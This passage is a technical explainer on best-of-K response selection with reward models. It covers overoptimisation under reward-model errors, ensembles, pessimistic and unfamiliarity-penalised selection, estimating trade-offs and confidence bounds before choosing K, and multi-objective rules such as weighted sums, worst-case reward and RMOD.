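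This changes if extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers exactly right and adds an error of 10 to 1,000 points to the other 1%, chosen at random, while true helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1. Whenever the candidates include such an answer, the one with the largest error is almost always chosen, and on average it's no more helpful than a single draw. The expected gain in helpfulness is therefore $0.99^K \times m(K)$. The table shows the changes in true helpfulness and harmlessness, in standard deviations, when the correlation between the two is −0.4.

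| K | Helpfulness, accurate score | Harmlessness, accurate score | Helpfulness, 1% large errors | Harmlessness, 1% large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.03 | −0.41 | +0.99 | −0.40 |
| 16 | +1.77 | −0.71 | +1.50 | −0.60 |
| 64 | +2.34 | −0.94 | +1.23 | −0.49 |
| 256 | +2.82 | −1.13 | +0.22 | −0.09 |

With the large errors, helpfulness peaks between 20 and 25 candidates and then falls. Harmlessness recovers as helpfulness falls, because the choice is becoming nearly random. A smaller loss of harmlessness therefore doesn't always mean that the selection has improved.

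Heavy-tailed errors work in the same way. The largest of K such errors grows faster than the best quality among K answers, so at large K the answer with the largest error is selected, whatever its quality. If the error is independent of quality, at worst the whole gain disappears. True quality falls below the reference model's average only if the overrated answers are also worse than average. That is a systematic error, like that of the earlier reward model that ranked the worst 1% of answers above all the others.

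### Gold reward models and ensembles

Having people judge the selected answers at every K would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. They found that larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. This account comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the experiment with openly available models.

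Coste and colleagues asked whether several reward models together are harder to fool than one. They trained five copies of a small reward model on the same data, with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, proportional to the variance of the five scores.

In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They tested K up to 12,500 and judged the responses with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They saw no overoptimisation at any K when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but they did see it with the mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than those of single reward models, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy.

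In the equal-variance example, averaging the scores of five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, which raises the gain from selection from 71% to 91% of what a perfect score would achieve. But if half of each model's error variance comes from a mistake that all five share, averaging doesn't reduce that half. The gain is then only 79%, and even an unlimited number of models would raise it to no more than 82%. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement doesn't remove shared errors either. If all five models overrate an answer, the lowest score is also too high, and the shared error produces no disagreement to penalise.

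In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found shared mistakes of this kind. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, but they also overrated one another's winners. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning, like the one in the Coste experiment, is therefore less diverse than it looks.

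On a task of summarising online posts, with the largest of the ensemble models, the selected summaries beat the reference model's as follows:

| Scores from | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model that was not trained on that data also rated the ensembles above single models.

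Eisenstein and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to look for behaviors that no ensemble prevented. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual consistency made them shorter and left fewer numbers in them. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these behaviors.

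Best-of-K could have a similar effect. If a reference model wrote lists 8% of the time and every member ranked lists above other responses, best-of-16 would return a list 74% of the time.

The Coste and Eisenstein teams disagree about how far ensembles solve the problem, and one likely reason is that their labels came from different sources. In the Coste experiment, the labels came from a gold model, sometimes with random flips, and random mistakes tend to average out. Most of the Eisenstein reward models learned from human preferences, and every model trained on the same preferences can pick up the same misleading pattern. The Coste result is therefore weaker evidence about a deployed assistant than the Eisenstein result.

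### Limiting how much more likely an answer can become

Huang and colleagues explain the decline at large K without assuming any particular kind of error. They take rewards between 0 and 1 and write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error over the reference model's responses to a prompt. Best-of-K makes any response at most K times as probable as it was under the reference model, so the mean squared error over the returned responses is at most Kε², and the average size of the error is at most √K × ε. If ε is 0.05, this limit is 0.2 at K = 16. At K = 400 the limit is uninformative because it is 1, the whole range of the reward.

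For example, suppose one answer in 400 is worthless but gets a perfect score, and the reward model scores the rest correctly. Then ε is 0.05. Best-of-16 returns a worthless answer at most 3.9% of the time, but best-of-400 can return one 63% of the time.

A small K has its own cost, because the candidates may include no good answer. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-K with a better model and bound how far its average true reward falls short. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

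$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{K} + \sqrt{K}\,\varepsilon$$

where C measures how much more probable the better model makes its own answers than the reference model does. The first term shrinks with K and the second grows, so the best K lies in between. Even at that K, the guaranteed shortfall is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves ε. Making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller thus improves the guarantee for best-of-K only about 100 times. Best-of-K does match the best method if the better model makes no single answer vastly more probable than the reference model does. This typically holds when answers are simply right or wrong.

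Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw K responses and score them.
2. Give each response a weight of (score − λ)/β if its score is above a threshold λ, and zero otherwise. Choose λ so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through the responses in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The developer sets β, and a larger β makes the choice more cautious. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8, and even a response with a perfect score becomes only 10 times as probable as before. The worthless answers above would then reach at most 2.5% of users, however large K is.

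Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and chemistry questions with K set to 8,192. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-K lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the pessimistic method left it about the same. With ArmoRM, the largest, best-of-K gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the team tuned β but not K.

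Sriraman and Block judge best-of-K more favorably because they use win rate instead of average reward. They argue that the average of a "true" reward may mean little, since annotators compare answers and don't report a number. They also object to judging the reward model by squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response is chosen. They count wrongly ranked pairs instead, which leads to the earlier result that a well-tuned best-of-K is optimal.

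Average reward and win rate lead to different conclusions because of rare responses with very large rewards. Missing one lowers average reward a lot but barely lowers win rate, since even a superb response can win only one comparison at a time. Win rate also counts a response that gets someone badly hurt as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull response. It is therefore better suited to choosing between writing styles than to choices that involve safety.

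Best-of-K can still overoptimise win rate if K is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing K candidates and returning one at random from the top 1/M of them. This makes no response more than about M times as probable as in a single draw, so increasing K no longer increases the risk of overoptimisation. With the earlier reward model that ranks the worst 1% of answers first, the true win rate is 52% for best-of-64 and 86% for a random pick from the top tenth of a large pool. The user still has to choose M, and the paper contains proofs but no experiments.

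### Penalising unfamiliar answers

These rules treat all high-scoring answers alike, including those whose scores are accurate. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that this makes the pessimistic method too conservative, and subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score.

The penalty is larger for less familiar answers. The researchers trained a small network on typical answers from the reference model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network's squared prediction error serves as the penalty because it is small for answers like those and large for unusual ones. The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward.

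They trained the network on GSM8K problems and tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any K up to 512, then the accuracy at K = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
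| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, though accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, so the gains there show how misleading that reward model was, not that combining the two scores generally helps.

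Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one case, the reward model's top answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first.

A penalty for unfamiliarity can fall on good answers and miss familiar ones that the reward model overrates. For example, if the reference model often pads its answers and the reward model favors longer answers, the padded answers will look familiar and escape the penalty. The researchers expect the method to work for safety too, but they tested only whether answers were correct.

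### What remains with a perfect score

Suppose a developer removed every error from the helpfulness score. Take the equal-variance example again, with a correlation of −0.4 between true helpfulness and harmlessness and an error unrelated to either. At K = 16, the changes in standard deviations are:

| Helpfulness score | True helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Half error | +1.25 | −0.50 |
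| Perfect | +1.77 | −0.71 |

The perfect score lowers harmlessness more because it is better at finding the most helpful answers, which tend to be less harmless. In both rows, harmlessness falls by 0.4 units for each unit of helpfulness gained. If the reward model's errors had favoured harmful answers, correcting them would have reduced this loss per unit, but only to 0.4. The remaining loss comes from the answers that the reference model writes. For example, when a user asks for insults to send to a neighbour, a perfect helpfulness score still ranks the insults above a refusal.

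## How to detect a trade-off before choosing K

A developer can measure most of these losses before any user sees an answer. The developer collects a few hundred prompts like those users will send, samples N responses to each from the reference model, and scores every response on every reward. The developer can then use these scores to calculate the average score best-of-K would get on each reward, for every K up to N, without generating more responses.

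### One set of responses for every K

1. Draw N responses to each prompt and score them all on the selection reward and on every other reward.
2. For each prompt, sort the responses from the lowest selection reward to the highest.
3. For each K, take a weighted average of the other reward, in which the i-th response has the weight below.
4. Average the results over prompts and compare them with the result for K = 1.

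$$w_i = \frac{\binom{i-1}{K-1}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

The weight is the probability that the i-th response ranks highest among K responses picked at random from the N. There are $\binom{N}{K}$ equally likely groups of K. The i-th response ranks highest in a group when the other K − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it, which is true of $\binom{i-1}{K-1}$ groups. Any K of the N responses are independent draws from the reference model, so each group is a valid sample of best-of-K, and the weighted average is unbiased.

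Suppose a prompt has four responses, with harmlessness scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 in rising order of helpfulness.

| Response | Harmlessness | Weight, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least helpful | 0.9 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.6 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Most helpful | 0.3 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Expected harmlessness** | | **0.65** | **0.48** | **0.38** | **0.30** |

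For K = 2, there are six pairs. The most helpful response wins the three pairs it belongs to, the third response wins two of the others, and the second wins one.

The weights can be computed without the binomial coefficients, which are enormous for large N. The top response has weight K/N, and multiplying the weight of the i-th response by (i − K)/(i − 1) gives the weight of the one ranked just below it.

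OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains this way of counting and cites an appendix of the WebGPT paper for the formal derivation. Coste and colleagues used it to plot gold score against K. In 2025, *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* called it standard practice.

Tied rewards can distort these weights. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) reports that storing rewards in a common 16-bit format left only 6% to 40% distinct values among the responses to a prompt. An ordinary sorting program leaves tied responses in the order they arrived in, so the later ones get too much weight. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) instead gives tied responses the average of their weights. If the second and third responses above were equally helpful, each would have a weight of 1.5/6 at K = 2, and expected harmlessness would be 0.50.

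### How precise the estimates are

Five hundred prompts with 64 responses each don't amount to 32,000 independent observations, because responses to the same prompt resemble one another. Shah and Li therefore treat a prompt together with all its responses as a single unit. To put an interval around an estimate:

1. For each prompt, compute the change in the other reward between K = 1 and the K of interest.
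2. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Average their changes.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Measuring the change in a reward for each prompt removes a lot of irrelevant variation. For example, a prompt that asks for insults has low harmlessness at every K, which would widen an interval around average harmlessness but not one around the average change.

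The estimates get noisier as K approaches N because the weight falls on fewer responses. The last column below is $1/\sum w_i^2$, the number of equally weighted responses whose average would be equally precise if the other reward were unrelated to the ranking.

| K (with N = 64) | Weight of the top response | Effective number of responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 64 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 27 |
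| 16 | 25% | 6.8 |
| 32 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 64 | 100% | 1 |

At K = 64, each prompt has only one group of 64 responses, so it contributes a single response. Shah and Li found a similar effect in simulations with eight equally good candidates and 16 noisy scores for each. The mean squared error of their estimate rose from 0.045 for best-of-4 to 0.182 for best-of-8.

An N of about four times the largest K under consideration is a reasonable compromise. For K = 16, generating 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 takes four times as much compute and raises the effective number from 1 to 6.8. Extra responses don't reduce the error from differences between prompts. If selection makes some kinds of answer much less harmless and doesn't affect others, only more prompts will make the estimate of the average more precise.

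### What the averages can hide

The same scores can answer several other questions at almost no cost.

The developer can use **within-prompt correlations** to check whether the formula from the normal model applies. For each prompt, the developer computes ρ × σ₂, then averages this over prompts and multiplies by m(K). Pooling all the responses first could reverse the sign. If the result agrees with the weighted estimates at every K, the relation between the rewards is probably close to linear over that range. If the two differ, as they would in the earlier example of a curved relation, a safe result at K = 16 is only weak evidence that K = 64 is safe.

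**A cross-reward table** shows how selecting by each reward changes all the rewards. To make one, the developer sorts the same responses by each reward in turn. The table below gives the changes at K = 16, measured in standard deviations. It assumes that the rewards are jointly normal, with invented correlations of −0.4 between helpfulness and harmlessness, −0.3 between helpfulness and conciseness, and +0.2 between harmlessness and conciseness.

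| Selection reward | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +1.77 | −0.71 | −0.53 |
| Harmlessness | −0.71 | +1.77 | +0.35 |
| Conciseness | −0.53 | +0.35 | +1.77 |

A table like this can reveal an unexpected conflict. Safety fell, for example, when Son and colleagues selected by instruction-following. The table is also another test of the normal model, which predicts that mirrored entries across the diagonal match. A curved relation between two rewards breaks this symmetry. If the second reward is highest at middling values of the first and falls off equally on both sides, selecting on the first lowers the second, but selecting on the second leaves the average of the first unchanged.

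**Results by prompt type** can reveal a severe loss on a small group, such as medical questions or requests for insults. The developer should choose the types in advance, because a search through many groups will find one that looks bad by chance. If a type makes up 5% of the prompts, the standard error of its average reward is about 4.5 times that of the whole set. It therefore makes sense to collect extra prompts of the rare and dangerous types, then weight each type by its share of real traffic in the overall average.

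**The share of responses below a floor** can reveal rare but serious failures. To calculate it, the developer replaces the other reward with 1 for each response below the floor and 0 for the rest, then applies the same weights. In the earlier example, only the most helpful of the four responses scores below a floor of 0.5, so the share is 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for K = 1 to 4.

Such failures may not show up in the average. Suppose 10 of 500 prompts each have one dangerous answer among their 64, and that this answer is the most helpful of the 64 but scores five standard deviations below the others on harmlessness. Going from K = 1 to K = 16 raises the share of dangerous answers 16-fold, from 0.03% to 0.5%. Average harmlessness falls by only about 0.02 standard deviations, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

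**The worst-case win rate**, used by Son and colleagues, is the share of prompts on which the returned response's lowest reward is higher than the lowest reward of a response from the reference model. It checks whether selection has lowered a response's weakest quality. The rewards must be on a common scale, and without selection the rate is 50% if ties are negligible. In the wasp example, the lowest standardised scores are −0.5 for A, 0 for B and C, and −2.5 for D. Picking by helpfulness returns D, which loses to the other three on this measure.

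A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, so it can supplement the floor but not replace it. Small differences in win rate also mean little. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the worst-case win rate was 59.1% for Son and colleagues' method and 57.6% for equally weighted selection. With 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, as large as the gap between them.

### A second judge

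All of these checks rely on the reward models' scores. Separating a real trade-off from overoptimisation, as in the comparison of three curves, requires a judge other than the reward model used for selection. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a paper on reward models for questions about images, used the subset weights with 64 responses per prompt. The reward model under test ranked the responses, and GPT-4o graded them.

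A language model that grades answers may give the same answer a different score each time, and selection favours answers with lucky scores, so asking the same judge again is not enough. Shah and Li propose scoring each candidate several times. With three scores, for example, they use two to choose the winner and the third to grade it, then rotate so that each score is used once for grading.

This removes the bias only if the scores' errors are independent. Shah and Li simulated 16 candidates with true quality between 0 and 1 and eight noisy scores each, and selected the best of four. When the errors had a correlation of 0.4, the held-out score overstated the winner's true quality by 0.18 on average. A judge that favours confident answers will favour them on every call, so a different judge or a human rater is safer. It is also safer to score harmlessness and helpfulness in separate calls,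 as Son and colleagues did, because one score may influence the other when a single call returns both.

Having people rate every response to 500 prompts would take 32,000 ratings with N = 64 responses per prompt. A cheaper design is to pick a few values of K, such as 1, 4 and 16, run best-of-K once per prompt for each value, and have people rate only the winners. With these three values, that takes at most 1,500 ratings, but the estimates are noisier.

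### One rating per prompt

Companies often have a log of prompts, each with one response and a user's verdict on that response. Schweisthal and colleagues worked out how to estimate the effect of K from such a log.

1. For each logged prompt, generate a pool of extra responses and score them with the selection reward model. Nobody has to rate them.
2. Use a separate model to predict the rating of every response, and compute the average predicted rating of best-of-K winners with the subset weights.
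3. For the logged response, subtract the predicted rating from the real one. Multiply the difference by the factor by which selection makes that response more probable, estimated from its rank in the pool, and add the result to step 2.

The correction in step 3 removes the average error of the predictions, however poor they are. But at large K only top-ranked responses matter, and few logged responses rank that high because they are ordinary draws from the reference model. A response that outscores 90% of the others has a factor of 3.3 at K = 16 but practically zero at K = 256. In a test on GSM8K problems, a log of 3,973 prompts was only as informative as about 25 prompts at K = 256 and about 10 at K = 512.

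Schweisthal and colleagues compared three rules for choosing K from values up to 256. The first always uses the largest K, and the second uses the K with the highest estimated accuracy. The third, called Safe Improvement, computes a lower confidence bound on the gain over K = 1 for each K. It picks the K with the highest bound if that bound is above zero, and K = 1 otherwise.

They repeated the choice of K 100 times with different logged responses. Each cell below gives the average accuracy gain over K = 1, in percentage points, followed by the harm rate, which is the share of repetitions in which the chosen K lowered accuracy, not the share of users who got a worse answer.

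| Reference model and reward model | Always K = 256 | Highest estimate | Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −1.50, 100% | −0.82, 73% | −0.19, 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.51, 100% | −0.09, 53% | −0.05, 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | +4.23, 0% | +4.51, 0% | +3.98, 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | +3.11, 0% | +2.91, 0% | +2.23, 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | +15.92, 0% | +15.07, 0% | +14.12, 0% |
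| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | +23.71, 0% | +22.91, 0% | +20.57, 0% |

Selecting with the weaker OASST reward model made the Qwen model worse at every tested K above 1. Choosing the K with the highest estimate led to a harmful K in 73% of repetitions, because the estimates at large K are noisy and the highest one is often high by luck. Safe Improvement avoided most of these errors. Where the reward model was good, Safe Improvement's caution made results 0.9 to 3.1 points worse than always using K = 256.

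With unlimited data, the rule should choose a harmful K at most 5% of the time, but in two of the six cases it did so 12% and 14% of the time. The confidence intervals were too narrow at large K, and when the researchers also allowed K = 512, the harm rate for Qwen rose from 14% to 33%. A version that used only the reweighted ratings, without predictions, lowered that rate to 1%, but was so conservative that Qwen gained only 0.38 of the available 3.11 points with the Skywork reward model.

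These tests measured only whether answers were correct. The calculation works for any rating, such as users' reports of unsafe answers, though if the harms are rare, there would be even less usable data at large K.

### Conflict in the preference data

A developer can look for conflicts even earlier, in the data used to train the reward models. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure for this in *Hummer*, called Alignment Dimension Conflict. They train a reward model on a whole preference dataset and record its accuracy on each quality. They then make one copy of the model for each quality and train that copy further on only the pairs for that quality. The measure is the average squared drop in accuracy on the other qualities, with improvements counted as zero.

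| Dataset | Qualities | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 2 | 85.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.2 |
| Hummer | 6 | 11.0 |
| Hummer-F | 6 | 9.6 |

Wu and colleagues built Hummer from UltraFeedback with GPT-4's help to reduce conflict. Hummer-F leaves out pairs whose scores differ only slightly. They say conflict was 8 to 10 times as high in the older datasets, but the figures in the table give ratios of about 6 to 9. If the units are squared percentage points, a typical fall was about 9 percentage points for Anthropic's data and 3 for Hummer.

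This measure can't predict the loss from best-of-K. A reward model may lose accuracy on harmlessness because further training erased some of what it had learned, even if helpful answers are no less harmless than others. Hummer also scores low even though its six qualities include conciseness and depth, and one would expect deeper answers to the same prompt to be less concise. Its score may be low partly because Wu and colleagues assigned each pair of responses to the one quality on which the two differed most.

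The measure is more useful as a hint about which pairs of rewards to examine. For example, further training on UltraFeedback's instruction-following pairs made the reward model prefer a harmful response to a safe one more often, by 8.5 percentage points in the paper's table and 10.4 in its text. Instruction-following and safety also conflicted when Son and colleagues selected responses by instruction-following.

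### A rule for choosing K

Safe Improvement asks whether one quality gets better. A developer who selects by helpfulness also needs to know whether the others get too much worse, so the rule needs limits as well:

1. Before looking at any results, set the largest acceptable fall in each other reward and the largest acceptable share of responses below each floor. Set them separately for each important prompt type.
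2. Estimate all the changes for K = 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about N/4, with confidence bounds.
3. Discard every K for which a bound lies beyond one of the limits.
4. Among the rest, choose the K with the highest lower bound on the gain in helpfulness, as rated by a second judge or by people. If no lower bound is above zero, use K = 1.
5. Check the chosen K on new prompts.

The bounds have to hold for all values of K and all rewards at once, because a developer who looks at thirty separate 95% bounds should expect one or two to fail. The developer can use resampling to set bounds that hold together. In each resample, the developer divides each estimate's error by that estimate's standard error and records the largest ratio. The 95th percentile of these largest ratios is the number of standard errors to allow on every estimate.

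Suppose harmlessness may fall by at most 0.5 standard deviations and the true correlation is −0.4. Suppose also that the standard error is 0.04 with 500 prompts and 0.02 with 2,000, and that the resampling gives a margin of 2.5 standard errors.

| K | Estimated change | Lower bound, 500 prompts | Lower bound, 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.46 |
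| 8 | −0.57 | −0.67 | −0.62 |

With 500 prompts the developer has to stop at K = 2, but with 2,000 they can use K = 4. Bounds on rare failures need a different calculation, because resampling a set with no failures always gives a failure rate of zero. If none of 500 returned answers falls below the floor, the true share of answers below it could still be as high as about 0.6%.

### Qualities that nobody measures

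This procedure can't detect a loss on a quality that has no score. Suppose the more helpful answers about wasps more often recommend a spray that also kills bees. If the correlation between helpfulness and safety for bees is −0.4, best-of-16 lowers safety for bees by 0.71 standard deviations, even if harmlessness and conciseness don't change. Human raters may also miss this loss if they are only asked which answer is more helpful. OpenAI concedes in its post that human preferences "can fail to measure what we really care about", but sets the problem aside.

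Someone may notice a drop in a quality that no score measures by reading the returned answers next to unselected answers to the same prompts. The developer can then write a score for that quality and apply it to the stored responses, without generating new ones. Until someone notices the drop, the only protection is a small K, and even best-of-4 can lower an unmeasured quality by as much as 1.13 standard deviations.

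## Selection rules that take several rewards into account

A developer can take the other rewards into account when choosing a response, instead of lowering K. Suppose the system has drawn three new candidates and standardised their scores.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Conciseness | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2.1 | −0.4 |
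| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Selecting by helpfulness alone returns A. Selecting by the equally weighted sum of the rewards returns B, which is slightly less helpful than A but much more harmless. Selecting by the worst-case reward, the lowest of a candidate's scores, returns C, the only candidate that is above average on every reward. A developer can also set a floor for harmlessness and conciseness and take the most helpful candidate that meets it. This returns B if the floor is −0.5 and C if it is 0.

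Each of these rules turns a candidate's scores into one number and returns the candidate with the highest number. This makes each rule best-of-K with a different selection reward, so the earlier limits on how far any quality can fall still apply.

### Weighted sums

The table gives the average changes in reward, in standard deviations, when a weighted sum is used for selection under the normal model with K = 16. The correlations are the same as earlier: −0.4 between helpfulness and harmlessness, −0.3 between helpfulness and conciseness, and +0.2 between harmlessness and conciseness.

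| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, conciseness) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | +1.77 | −0.71 | −0.53 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | +0.37 | +1.00 | +1.12 |
| 41%, 32%, 27% | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

Equal weights produce unequal gains here, because harmlessness and conciseness tend to rise together and both tend to fall as helpfulness rises.

Developers rarely know how much users care about each quality, but this may not matter for a particular pool. If harmlessness and conciseness split the remaining weight equally, A wins only when helpfulness has more than 73% of the total. A more serious weakness of adding scores is that a very high score can make up for a very low one. A fourth candidate with scores of 4.0, −1.5 and −0.3 would have a sum of 2.2 and beat B, even though it has the lowest harmlessness score of the four.

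The weights can also be misleading if some rewards vary more than others. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Swiss-Knife* that a reward's influence on a weighted sum is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation within the pool. Their system writes an answer in steps. At each step it chooses among seven continuations, which three scorers rate for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as the honesty scores. By their calculation, equal weights would give honesty 8.9% of the influence instead of a third.

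They therefore standardise each reward within the pool, using the mean and standard deviation of the seven candidates' scores. To test this, they had a language model grade answers to 60 prompts under seven sets of weights. Without standardisation, quality fell from 0.79 to 0.60 and honesty from 0.66 to 0.41, while safety barely changed. This fits the prediction that honesty would lose most of its influence. But the test also removed standardisation from a later step that combines these scores with the results of a tournament between the candidates, so unequal reward scales may explain only part of the loss.

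The full system had a balanced score (the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty) of 0.797, compared with 0.750 for the unmodified model and 0.742 for best-of-N. Changing the weights had little effect. The balanced score varied by 0.028 across the seven sets of weights, about as much as it did for the unmodified model, which doesn't use the weights. Giving honesty all the weight produced less honest answers than some mixtures did. The system generated 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unmodified model.

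Standardising scores within a small pool can exaggerate minor differences. A, B and C differ little in conciseness, so standardising their scores again within the pool cuts B's lead over C in the equal sum from 0.9 to less than 0.1. Standardising within the pool also hides how good the whole pool is, so if every candidate is dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets a high harmlessness score.

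### The highest worst-case reward

For cases where nobody knows the right weights, Yoon and colleagues proposed maximising the worst-case reward:

$$\text{choose the response } y_k \text{ with the highest } \min_g R_g(y_k)$$

where g runs over the rewards. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest reward in it, and it equals that reward when all the weight falls on it. The rule therefore maximises a response's score under the least favourable weights any user could have.

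The rule doesn't need weights, but the rewards must share a scale and a zero point. If a reward model scored every response one point too low on harmlessness, the lowest scores would be −0.4 for B and −0.5 for C, and the rule would return B instead of C. The equal sum would still return B, because the error lowers every candidate's sum by the same amount. If one reward is the lowest for every candidate, the others have no effect on the choice.

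Son and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), which usually selects short blocks of text. For each block, it aims to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\;\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is a probability distribution over possible next blocks, and V_g(π) is the average final value of reward g that the value function predicts when the next block is drawn from π. The weights w are non-negative and add up to one. The parameter λ sets how much the rewards count relative to the KL divergence from the reference model.

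For fixed weights, the best π multiplies each block's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g}$. Substituting this into the objective leaves only the weights to find. The remaining problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. RMOD approximates the solution as follows:

1. Draw K blocks and predict every reward for each one.
2. Start from equal weights and apply the update below a set number of times.
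3. Keep the block with the highest weighted sum.

$$w_g \leftarrow w_g \exp\Big(-\eta \sum_k \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_k)\, e^{\lambda \sum_h w_h V_h(z_k)}\, \lambda\, w_g V_g(z_k)\Big)$$

The step size η controls how fast the weights change. A reward with mostly positive predictions loses weight, and one with mostly negative predictions gains it. The table shows this for A, B and C, treated as three equally likely blocks, with λ = 0.5 and η = 1. The weights are rescaled to add up to 100%.

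| Updates | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Conciseness | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | B |
| 1 | 26.5% | 35.5% | 38.0% | B |
| 4 | 17.4% | 36.1% | 46.5% | C |

Son and colleagues found that a high λ concentrates the weight on the worst reward, while a low λ makes RMOD behave much like equal weighting. At a low λ, the weights stay nearly equal because each update is tiny and the algorithm stops early. Solving the problem exactly at a very low λ would instead put all the weight on the reward with the lowest average.

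RMOD aims to keep the average of each reward high, so it can choose a different response from Yoon's rule. Suppose three equally likely candidates score (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.5, 0.5) on two rewards. Yoon's rule returns the third. RMOD weights the two rewards equally, because choosing the first two candidates equally often gives an average of 1 on both rewards. It then returns one of those two, even though its lowest reward is 0.

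### How much worst-case selection gains

With 16 candidates per 16-token block, RMOD's average worst-case reward, as scored by the reward models, was 1.27, compared with 1.12 for equal weights. With 8 candidates, RMOD reached 1.13.

RMOD's advantage over equal weights nearly disappears when GPT-4o judges the answers. The worst-case win rate was then 59.1% for RMOD and 57.6% for equal weights, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

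Son and colleagues also tested ordinary best-of-K, using the reward models' scores for whole answers. The table gives the same judged win rate.

| Selection by | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 53.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| Equal weights | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness alone | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| Helpfulness alone | 54.9% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 58.5% |

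At K = 16, selecting by the worst-case reward did worse than selecting by helpfulness alone on a measure meant to favour balanced answers. Selecting by helpfulness alone also scored within 0.6 points of RMOD and took about a third as long per token.

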